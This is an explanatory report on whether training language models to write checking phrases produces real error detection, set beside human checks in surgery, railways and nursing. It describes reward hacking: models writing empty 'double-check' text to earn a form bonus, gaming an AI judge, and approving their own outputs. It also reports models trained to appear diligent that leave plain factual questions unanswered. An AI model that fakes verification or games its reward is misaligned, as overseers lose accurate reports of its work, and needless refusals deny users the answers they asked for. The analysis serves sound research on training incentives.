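# Does training AI models to verbalize checks make them catch errors?

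## What a verbalized check is, and how language models come to write one

A verbalized check is a spoken or written statement that a piece of work is being verified or has been verified. Surgical teams say them aloud before an operation. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, write them while working through a problem. In both settings, anyone can observe the statement, but it is much harder to tell whether any checking took place.

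In its Surgical Safety Checklist manual, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2009) asks the operating team to pause before the first incision and confirm aloud the patient's name, the procedure and where the incision will be made. In WHO's sample wording, a nurse asks, "Does everyone agree that this is patient X", and names the operation, a right-sided hernia repair. The surgeon, anesthetist and nurse must then each say they agree.

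In a language model, a verbalized check is a sentence such as "Let me double-check my calculations", which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give as an example of verification in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. They had DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solve 38 SAT math problems, then sorted the 3,087 sentences it wrote into seven kinds. About a fifth of the sentences in the test set were judgments of correctness. The labels are based on what a sentence appears to do in the text, so they don't show whether the model redid any calculation.

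### When a check is more than words

A check is substantive if its verdict depends on whether an error is present and affects what happens next. Ritual verification is a verbalized check that fails at least one of these conditions. Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the work had been different, so a single case observed from outside can be misleading.

When most work is right, most good checks find no errors. Suppose a nurse compares the name on the patient's wristband with the operating list and finds that they match, so the operation goes ahead. The check changed nothing, but it was still substantive, because if the wrong patient had been on the table, the nurse would have said so and the team would have stopped.

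The nurse could also recite the same words from habit while looking at the instrument tray. An onlooker would hear no difference, but the recitation is a ritual because the nurse would say the same thing with the wrong patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tells hospitals that adapt the checklist to make sure staff read every item aloud "without reliance on memory". That should help prevent skipped items, but it probably does less to prevent answers given without looking.

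A check can also find an error but not lead to a correction. For example, a nurse may count the sponges and report that one is missing, but the surgeon carries on closing the wound. To prevent this, WHO says the person running the checklist should stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step, though WHO concedes that this may irritate colleagues. A language model makes the same mistake when it writes that a result does not match and then gives that result as its final answer.

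Some substantive checks are never verbalized. For example, a surgeon may glance at the scan, see that the mark is on the wrong side and move to the other without saying anything. The lack of a verbalized check is therefore poor evidence that nobody checked.

How a checker phrases the question also matters. A check is primed when the first checker has already said what the second should find, and independent when nobody has told the second checker what to expect. WHO's sample question is primed because it supplies the name and the operation and leaves the others to agree. Asking the patient to state both would be closer to an independent check. When a model rereads its own solution, the check is always primed, because its earlier answer is in the text it is reading.

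The idea of verification as ritual comes from the sociology of organizations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and public agencies adopt many formal procedures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the procedures help the work. These procedures often conflict with daily work, and close inspection would record those conflicts. Organizations therefore let their actual work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling", and inspection becomes a ceremony. They expected less of this where outsiders can easily judge the product. They thought the confidence that ceremony creates may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts, so they did not consider it fraudulent.

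*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999; first published in 1997) applied this line of thought to auditing. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued that the new demands on audits fit poorly with what audits can do, and that audits often have damaging side effects on the organizations they examine. To explain why auditing keeps growing despite so much criticism, Power (2019) argued in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that organizations reshape themselves to be auditable, and that routinely producing records trains people to keep producing them. He also allowed that records can reveal a value that would otherwise go unnoticed.

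This report uses "ritual verification" more narrowly, to mean a check that would not catch errors, whatever else it achieves. For example, a surgical pause that would never catch a wrong patient might still get staff who haven't met to introduce themselves, and better communication is one of WHO's stated aims. The pause would still be ritual as a check on the patient's identity.

### Counting detections and false alarms

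To find out whether a verdict depends on the error, an experimenter needs many cases and has to know the truth about each. The usual device is the planted error, one that the experimenter puts in deliberately, at a known place, to see whether the checker reports it. The detection rate is the share of errors present that the checker reports. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker reports as wrong. Take an invented checker who reads 200 solutions, 40 of them with a planted error:

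| | Reports an error | Passes the solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct solution | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%. A checker who approves every solution scores 0% on both, yet gives the right verdict on 160 of the 200 solutions. A checker who objects to every solution scores 100% on both. The two rates are equal for each of these checkers because their verdicts don't depend on whether a solution contains an error.

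In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from every stage of its training, writes "wait" more often after a mistake. They gave the model the opening steps of a solution, either all correct or with one planted arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning (explained below), "wait" followed 47.1% of the flawed openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%.

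Both rates rose, so it takes a little arithmetic to say whether the signal improved. Kou and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. With H for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they separate; it rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The second, c, falls as the checker objects more readily, whether or not there is an error; it dropped from 0.46 to 0.01. Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better sign of an error and also made the model more likely to say it overall. The test covers only planted arithmetic slips and does not measure whether the model went on to fix them.

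### How the sentence gets into a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Developers have recent models write at length before answering, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may contain self-verification, in which the model judges whether its own answer or step is correct. Text after a first answer is confirmatory reflection if it leaves the answer unchanged, and corrective reflection if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Confirmatory reflection can still be a real check, since a check that works leaves a right answer unchanged.

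Researchers often find these passages by searching for keywords, so the counts are cruder than they sound. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a list of 17 expressions, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". In DeepSeek-R1's output, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the matches.

A language model can learn to write checking phrases through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate written examples. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make each token of an example more probable, given the tokens before it. Training minimizes −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum treats the words "let me double-check" like any others, and no term in it measures whether the check found anything.

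The checks a model imitates therefore depend on who wrote the examples and how. In *S²R* (2025), researchers prompted existing models to verify answers and noticed that the models tended to solve the problem again and compare results. They then instructed the models to verify without re-solving, and used a language model as judge to discard invalid checks. This filtering improves the examples, but a model trained on them may still learn only to write sentences that look like checks, without examining the answer.

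In reinforcement learning, the model learns from solutions it writes itself, often several per problem, rather than from text it is given to copy. A scoring rule assigns each solution a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring solutions more probable and those of low-scoring ones less probable. This process can make a phrase more common only after the phrase appears in the model's attempts.

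*SRPO* (2025), a report on one reinforcement learning method, found that reflective wording became more frequent during training and took this to demonstrate that the model "develops 'self-verification' ability". Kou and colleagues later traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Their study included 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models (models fresh from general training on text) that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a standard set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate reasoning traces, also from bases that hardly used the word, took it up. In OLMo-3, its frequency jumped from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a late stage of general training in which the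 developers had included reasoning traces.

If a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make it use the word more or less often. One released recipe took OLMo-3 from about 5 to almost 13 uses per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "Wait" to plant the word, then applied their own recipe. Afterward the word did not appear once in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. So a rising count does not by itself show that a model has gained a new ability, and a model can get much better at math while the word disappears. It might be checking in other words, checking silently, or getting more steps right the first time. All these runs used English-language math and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

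Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar division by altering models' internal activity. They searched each base model for directions in that activity that bring on a given behavior, such as verifying an intermediate result. Then, as the base model wrote, they used signals from its trained counterpart to decide when to switch each behavior on. If this hybrid performs almost as well as the trained model, training must mostly have taught the model when to use behaviors it already had. On average, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models when training had used reinforcement learning alone, and 11% when the trained model had imitated another model's traces. On grade-school word problems, for example, one 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its hybrid 95.5% and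 the reinforcement-trained model 97.2%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The claim about imitation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, the low figure could also mean that their search for directions worked badly on those models. Still, counting words and intervening on internal activity are different enough methods that their rough agreement is some evidence for the conclusion.

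### What a reward can be for

In reinforcement learning the scoring rule decides which texts become more common, and a developer who wants checking can write the rule in several ways:

- An outcome reward is for a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning text says.
- A form reward is for text that looks like checking, whatever the check finds.
- A verdict reward is for judging rightly whether an answer is correct.

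Suppose a problem's answer is 12. A model that writes 14, adds "Let me double-check. Yes, 14 is right," and stops earns only the form reward. If it had written "No, 14 is wrong" and stopped, it would have earned the form and verdict rewards, but not the outcome reward, because it never gave the right answer. If it had then answered 12, it would have earned all three. A model that writes 12 immediately, without checking, earns only the outcome reward.

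The form reward doesn't depend on either condition for a substantive check. Under an outcome reward, checking increases the reward only when it leads to more correct answers, and a silent check does so as well as a written one. A verdict reward directly encourages judgments that track errors, but it doesn't depend on what the model does with those judgments. When most answers are right, a model can also earn this reward often without detecting any errors. For example, a model that solves 80% of its problems and approves every answer receives the verdict reward 80% of the time.

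## Why paying for visible checks need not produce real ones: the incentive argument

Developers who add a form reward hope that a model that writes more checking text will also catch more errors. The argument against this hope depends on four premises. Here, a "real" check means a substantive one and an "empty" check means a ritual one.

1. The form reward depends only on the text, so real and empty checks earn the same bonus.
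2. The model can write empty checks. "I have verified this and it is correct" takes about ten tokens and no arithmetic.
3. A real check has a cost that an empty one avoids, such as extra length or the risk of changing a right answer.
4. Training makes higher-scoring behavior more common.

If all four conditions hold, the form reward can score checking text higher than no checking text, but it cannot score real checks higher than empty ones. Only the rest of the reward can do that, and only when real checks fix enough errors to outweigh their drawbacks.

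*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) used a form reward of this kind. The model received 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus of up to 1 for words such as "wait" and "verify", counting at most 20. It received the bonus whether or not its answer was right, and the maximum bonus was half the difference between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one.

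### A small model of the payoffs

Suppose a model's first answer is wrong with probability p. A real check finds and fixes a share d of the wrong answers, spoils a share f of the right ones, and costs c. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the trainer adds a bonus b for visible checking text. The average rewards are:

- No check: 1 − p
- Empty check: 1 − p + b
- Real check: 1 − p + p·d − (1 − p)·f − c + b

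Both kinds of check earn b, so it cancels when we compare them. A real check beats an empty one only if

p·d − (1 − p)·f > c

Take d = 0.6, f = 0, c = 0.05 and b = 0.1, and compare a model that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time:

| | No check | Empty check | Real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, no bonus | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| p = 0.2, with bonus | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
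| p = 0.05, no bonus | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| p = 0.05, with bonus | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

At p = 0.2, real checks earn the highest reward with or without the bonus, so the bonus achieves nothing. At p = 0.05, the model wouldn't check without the bonus, because it earns 0.95 by not checking and 0.93 by checking. With the bonus, it writes empty checks. It gets 95% of its answers right in both cases, so the bonus doesn't make them worse. But the developer loses some information, because the absence of written checks would have shown that the model wasn't checking.

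The bonus cancels out of the comparison between real and empty checks only if both earn the same amount. If the bonus grows with the number of checking words and space is limited, an empty check may earn more, because it can repeat "wait" in the space that a real check needs for arithmetic. A larger bonus would then make real checks less rewarding relative to empty ones.

### The risk grows as errors become rarer

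With these numbers and f = 0, a real check is worth doing only when p is above c/d, or about 8.3%. Successful training lowers p, so a model could start with real checks and end with empty ones while writing the same amount of checking text. People who check for faults they almost never encounter may face a similar problem.

The problem would remain even if checks took no effort (c = 0). A real check would still have to fix more answers than it spoils, which requires the false alarm rate f to be below p·d/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of those errors the check catches. With d = 0.6, that limit is 15% when p = 0.2, about 3.2% when p = 0.05, and 0.6% when p = 0.01. When nearly every answer is right, a model that acts on false alarms can therefore spoil more answers than it fixes, even if false alarms are rare.

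In practice, c is rarely zero. Many developers penalize long answers, and even without a penalty, a longer answer is more likely to be cut off by the length limit.

The threshold also applies to each problem separately, so a model might check its work on hard problems and not on easy ones. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, came close to testing this, though without a bonus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for right answers and another, potentially just as large, for short ones. On grade-school problems, where the model had been 92% accurate, words such as "wait" and "check" went from appearing once every 105 tokens on average to once every 814. On a hard competition exam, where it had been 48% accurate, they went only from once every 85 tokens to once every 99.

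The incentive argument predicts this pattern, though counting words can't show which of the checks were real. Accuracy on the grade-school problems also fell by almost six points, so the training had removed some useful text. That is still consistent with the argument, because a large enough reward for brevity outweighs the benefit of even useful checks.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

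Economists studied the general problem long before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

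In the main version of their model, the worker has limited attention, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They apply this to a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how careful and helpful the contractor is. If the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor will do some work without a bonus, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for punctuality.

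The conclusion changes if one task makes the other easier. For a teacher who is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, their formula for the best rate of pay for the measured task reduces to:

α = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing the measured task adds to that cost. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls, sometimes below zero. If the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises. For checking, the best rate depends partly on whether writing a check makes it easier or harder to do one.

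*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI training. It proves that a model will put too little effort into any kind of quality that its evaluators don't measure. However, the proof assumes that each kind of quality depends only on the effort spent on it. This excludes the possibility that writing a check helps the model perform it, so the proof can't show whether writing checks has that effect.

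Checking also differs from creative thinking in the teacher example because an outcome reward measures it indirectly, through the answers that real checks fix. As errors become rarer, real checks fix fewer answers, and real checking comes closer to being an unmeasured task.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the payoff table, without the bonus, the model that is wrong 20% of the time writes checking text and the one that is wrong 5% of the time does not, so the text reliably indicates a real check. Once the bonus is added, both models write it, and it no longer indicates a real check.

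In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a severe case when they rewarded a model only for the quality of its reasoning, which another language model judged against a reference solution. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% at first, but later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps, while the reward reached its maximum. The model had learned to write long answers that the judge scored highly, even though they eventually had nothing to do with the question.

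In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that training can teach models to appear careful instead of answering. They trained small models against reward models, which score answers by predicting which ones a judge would prefer. Neither of the two reward models used in this training could verify facts, but one gave higher scores to what they call "displays of diligence". Two models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

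### Does training follow the payoffs?

The fourth premise doesn't require a model to weigh up payoffs or to intend to deceive anyone. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can read off a model's outputs, such as containing an empty check, the change in its average level T over one training step is

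ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. A trait spreads if the outputs that show it gain probability, even when nobody chose to reward it. The equation closely tracked changes in a half-billion-parameter model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong hints.

Training can spread only what a model already writes, which also limits the incentive argument. If most of the model's checks are real, a bonus will at first spread mostly real ones. Suppose that half of a model's attempts contain no check, 45% contain a real one and 5% an empty one. With the payoffs for p = 0.05, a real check earns 0.08 more than no check and only 0.02 less than an empty one. Real checks would become more common for a while, mainly by replacing attempts with no check, before empty checks slowly overtook them, so an experimenter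 who stopped early could conclude that the bonus had worked.

### The objection that writing is computing

The main objection is that the premises separate the form of a check from its substance too sharply. A language model does limited computation for each token, but it can build on the tokens it has already written, so writing lets it do calculations that need many sequential steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without written steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems.

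Suppose a solution contains the line 17 × 24 = 418. A model could write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and the total is 408". Writing those steps is itself the check, and they reveal the error. If the model instead writes "Let me double-check 17 × 24. Yes, 418", it has done no visible work.

Theoretical results suggest that a stock phrase won't add much. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of steps adds little power if its length grows logarithmically with the problem's size, and more if it grows linearly. The content of the steps matters too. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), replacing the written steps of small transformers with filler or a restatement of the question reduced accuracy to the level possible without any steps, which was chance on the most sequential tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise found a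 benefit only on tasks that must be done in sequence.

The objection is therefore stronger when a developer rewards worked steps than when the reward is for words. The payoff model can include this by giving the empty check its own cost, e. A real check then wins if

p·d − (1 − p)·f > c − e

If the bonus requires a full recalculation, faking one takes almost as much text as doing it. With e = 0.04 and p = 0.05, the real check now earns 1.03 and the empty one 1.01. A model can still fake the recalculation by working backward from the answer it already has and writing "340 + 78 = 418".

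Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with no added reward, a reward for checking words, or a reward for worked steps, then giving each copy solutions with and without planted errors. If the reward for checking words raised the detection rate without a matching rise in false alarms, it would have produced some real checking. Another copy, trained to write equally long filler, would show whether length alone was responsible. Final accuracy is weaker evidence. Deng and colleagues raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 82.1% partly by penalizing answers with too few reflective words, but they changed the length reward at the same time.

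### Can an outcome reward keep checks honest?

Another objection is that developers rarely use a form reward alone. If they also reward right answers heavily, real checks should score higher than empty ones. In the payoff model, raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to R lowers the threshold error rate from c/d to c/(R·d). With R = 10, real checks score higher whenever the model is wrong more than about 0.8% of the time. A strong outcome reward therefore helps a great deal, but empty checks still score higher below some error rate. Even there, a model may keep making real checks out of habits it learned on harder problems.

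The way the trainer processes rewards complicates this. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt is right, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and has no effect. With eight independent attempts, this happens 17% of the time when p, the chance that an attempt is wrong, is 0.2, and 66% of the time when p is 0.05. In one run by Tan and colleagues, the share of groups that were all right or all wrong rose from about 40% to 69%.

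When every attempt in a group is right, only the bonus and the cost of checking can distinguish one attempt from another. Suppose two attempts contain real checks and earn 1.05, and two contain empty checks and earn 1.10. After the division, the real checks score −1 and the empty ones +1. The scores would be the same if b and c were ten times smaller. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this cancellation in groups where every attempt failed, using a small reward for predicting what would happen next in a simulated household. Changing the size of that reward tenfold made no difference, and the model ended up predicting well but almost never completing its task. The algebra is the same when every attempt succeeds, but the study did not test checking text.

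The same division can also help real checks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts earn the same reward. If one attempt in eight is wrong, the division changes that attempt's score from −0.875 to about −2.65. A rare error therefore has a large effect, but only if it appears among the attempts.

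An outcome reward also has to come from outside the model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a model's own verdicts as its reward, without safeguards, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They attribute the fall to the model learning to approve almost everything.

A trainer could also weaken the first premise by auditing some of the checks and penalizing empty ones. At p = 0.05, an average penalty of just over 0.02 per empty check would make real checks more rewarding than empty ones. Wang and colleagues audited answers rather than checks, and found that frequent small penalties improved quality more than rare large ones that averaged the same amount.

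To test whether an outcome reward alone keeps checks real, researchers could hold it and the reward for visible checks fixed and measure how often the model catches planted errors as its own error rate falls. If the incentive argument is right, detection will decline while the amount of checking text stays about the same. If detection does not decline even when the model rarely makes errors, the outcome reward, or habits learned under it, is keeping the checks real.

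## Controlled experiments with human checkers

Researchers have long tested human checkers by planting errors, mostly in hospitals. But the best evidence for saying a check aloud comes from an experiment that tested a habit of Japanese railway workers and counted people's own slips rather than planted errors.

### Pointing and calling

Pointing and calling means pointing at a signal, switch or gauge and saying its state aloud before acting on it. In an example from The Japan Times, a worker checking that a valve is open looks at it, calls "Valve open!", then points and calls "OK!" By one account, the habit began in the early 1900s with Yasoichi Hori, a steam-train driver who was supposedly losing his sight and called each signal to the fireman, who called it back. A railway manual included this exchange by 1913, and the pointing came later. Train conductors now often point and call alone.

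The standard laboratory test was first run in 1994 at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*, built on a 1965 experiment. Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) describe that earlier experiment in *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*. In the 1994 test, participants responded to five visual signals, shown one at a time in random order. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called, or did neither.

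A chart from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare shows the share of wrong button presses in the 1994 test under all four conditions. The share was 2.38% when people did neither half of the routine, 1.00% when they did only one half, 0.75% when they did only the other, and 0.38% when they did both, which is about 84% lower than with neither. If the two halves worked independently, doing both would leave about 0.32% (2.38 × 0.42 × 0.315). The actual figure is close to that, so neither half made the other redundant.

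In a second experiment, Haga and colleagues used a misleading signal to trigger the wrong response, and pointing and calling reduced those errors as well.

It is less clear why it works. In *指差しが眼球運動に及ぼす効果*, a study of pointing and eye movements, Haga (2007) lists four explanations. Pointing may direct attention to the target. Using eyes, ears, mouth and muscles may make the confirmation more reliable. Speaking and moving may keep the worker alert. Or the routine may prevent hasty mistakes by delaying the worker's response. At that point only the delay had any experimental support, from the response times in the 1996 study.

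If pointing and calling reduces errors mainly through the delay it causes, the words may not matter much. The test can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the words, because none of the four conditions made people wait silently for as long as pointing and calling takes.

Haga examined part of the first explanation, asking whether people are more likely to look at the target when they point at it. Even if they are, they may look at it without noticing what is wrong.

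Shinohara and colleagues found no gain in accuracy on a different task. Twenty people judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue before each pair told them which rule to use. When the rule kept changing, they responded faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out, but they made about as many mistakes. They got 2.5% of all responses wrong, close to the 2.38% in the railway test without pointing or calling, so the task was probably hard enough to show an improvement. A more likely reason for the lack of improvement is that people called out the rule rather than the digits. This could help them remember what to do, but it didn't make them check the digits again.

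All of these experiments were short, so they couldn't test how the routine works after years of use. Someone who has just learned it probably pays attention to each call, but a conductor who has called "OK" at the same station for ten years may not. Shinohara and colleagues also warn that the routine can backfire when a worker has many signals to check, because it takes time and adds to fatigue.

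Workers may also stop pointing and calling. For *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, a thesis on the habit in construction, Hamaguchi (2021) observed a site in Osaka from 9:30 to 15:00, with a lunch break. Workers did not point and call in any of the 70 tasks that required it.

### False statements before surgery

In pointing and calling, workers read out something they can see. WHO's surgical checklist prescribes a pause before an operation, called a time-out, in which most of the team listens while someone else reads. Two senior pediatric surgeons at a German hospital tested whether the listeners would catch a mistake.

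Over 16 months, surgical teams carried out 1,800 operations with time-outs, and the two surgeons deliberately misstated one detail in 120 of them. Random lists determined which operations would include an error and what kind. The surgeon might give the wrong name, gender or age (within 50% of the true age), switch left and right, or name another operation on the same part of the body. Apart from the investigators, only the chief of anesthesia and the director of operative services knew about the study. The surgeons kept the errors to fewer than one operation in ten so that the teams wouldn't come to expect them.

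An error counted as detected if anyone in the room challenged it before the physicians' part of the time-out ended. If nobody did, the surgeon had to correct it before continuing. For example, after saying that a child had no allergies, the surgeon might remember that the mother had mentioned an amoxicillin allergy.

The researchers expected the teams to catch more than 90% of the errors, based on experience in their own department, and chose the number of errors by assuming a true rate of about 95%. The teams caught 65 of the 120, or 54%. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since a sample of this size implies a true rate between about 45% and 63%. Skipped steps can't explain it either, because the teams completed every step of the time-out in all 120 cases.

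Teams challenged 77% of the wrong genders but only 30% of the wrong ages. A wrong gender is easy to notice, while a wrong age may sound plausible unless the listener knows the right one or looks it up.

Anesthesiologists made 64% of the challenges, nurses 28%, surgeons in training 6% and medical students 1%. These are shares of the errors that somebody challenged, so they don't show how many errors each group would have caught alone. Anesthesiologists may have made the most challenges partly because they need to know a patient's age, weight and allergies to do their own job, and because they have lines to speak in the time-out. Trainees and students mostly listen, and may find it harder to contradict the senior surgeon.

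The researchers recorded only what people said aloud and did not ask anyone afterward why they had stayed silent, so it is difficult to say how many errors people failed to notice. A student who heard the mistake and kept quiet counts as a miss. This is the right way to count when judging the time-out as a safeguard, because an error that someone notices but doesn't mention goes through anyway. But deciding how to improve the time-out requires knowing why students stayed silent, since attention training won't help a student who is afraid to speak.

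The teams never challenged a correct detail in the 120 time-outs, although each contained several. So the time-out was not a ritual in the strict sense of passing good and bad work alike. It was a weak check with almost no false alarms. When a time-out ends without an objection, the chance that one of its details is wrong falls to a little under half its earlier level. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the department believed.

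The format may have contributed. The surgeon, the most senior person in the room, stated the details before asking whether everyone agreed, so the check was primed. The experiment had no comparison group in which, for example, a nurse read the details from the wristband without hearing the surgeon's version first, so it can't show how much the priming reduced error detection. It was also limited to a single department, and the same two surgeons made all the errors.

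### A second nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested this practice by randomly assigning 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Each pair treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scenario contained two planted errors: a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a wrong vial.

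ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, a guide from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the detection rates:

| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

The double check helped with both errors, but two-thirds of the double-checkers still missed the wrong dose. The evidence for the dose is also weak because the numbers are small. The 43 pairs were split about evenly, so detection rates of 33% with the double check and 9% without it correspond to roughly seven pairs and two. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. For the vial, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

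Pfeiffer (2020) offers a reason why the dose error was so much harder to catch. Pfeiffer defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A nurse can find a wrong vial that way. But the dose error was in the prescription itself, so a syringe that matched the prescription would still hold the wrong amount. To catch the error, a nurse had to ask whether the prescription made sense, which Pfeiffer would call critical thinking rather than checking.

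On this view, a second nurse who repeats the same comparison can find only the errors that the comparison would reveal. What the comparison covers may then matter as much as how many people make it. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which second nurses, working from a checklist, tried to detect that a drug was meant for a different patient. They detected the error 15% of the time when the checklist didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers and 80% of the time when it did.

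A second person can also make things worse. According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, in some of the trial's pairs the less experienced nurse suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. These nurses were clearly discussing their findings as they went, so their verdicts were not independent.

### Independent checks and reduced effort

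Safety guides usually recommend that the second nurse check without knowing what the first one found. In ISMP's example of a primed check, which breaks this rule, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. Until recently there was little evidence on whether independence helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found only three that reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

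Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a trial designed to fill this gap. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair prepared some sets of drugs with one nurse checking alone and other sets with both nurses checking separately, in random order. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error and detected the error in 72.2% of them.

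| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

The ratio compares double with single checking after a statistical adjustment for other differences, so it doesn't exactly match the percentages beside it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Overall, independent double checking caught about 11% more errors than single checking. The benefit came from experienced nurses, with no measurable improvement among early-career nurses.

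Two checkers who each catch a share q of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, should together catch

1 − (1 − q)²

With q = 0.663, the formula gives 88.6%, but the nurses achieved 77.7%. Some shortfall is normal, since errors that are hard for one nurse tend to be hard for the other. For early-career nurses, the formula gives 92.7%, but they achieved only 67.0%. Shared difficulty alone can't explain that, because even a second checker who caught nothing should have left the rate at 73.0%.

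The researchers attribute the result to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a task when other people share it. They compared nurses' performance when checking alone and when checking first of two. Early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they worked alone. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught roughly 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them. The second check then seems to have caught some of the errors the first missed, but the two checks together caught no more than one careful nurse would have.

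Even a nurse who isn't lazy has reason to put less effort into a check when a colleague will also check. In the payoff model of the previous section, a real check was worth p·d, the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that the check fixes. If a second checker will catch a share q of the errors anyway, the first check is worth only p·d·(1 − q). With q at about two-thirds, it loses two-thirds of its value but takes as much effort as before. Nurses probably don't think about it in those terms. The trial measured errors caught, not effort, so the loafing is an inference. Nurses might also do worse in pairs because the procedure is unfamiliar or because a colleague is waiting for them to finish.

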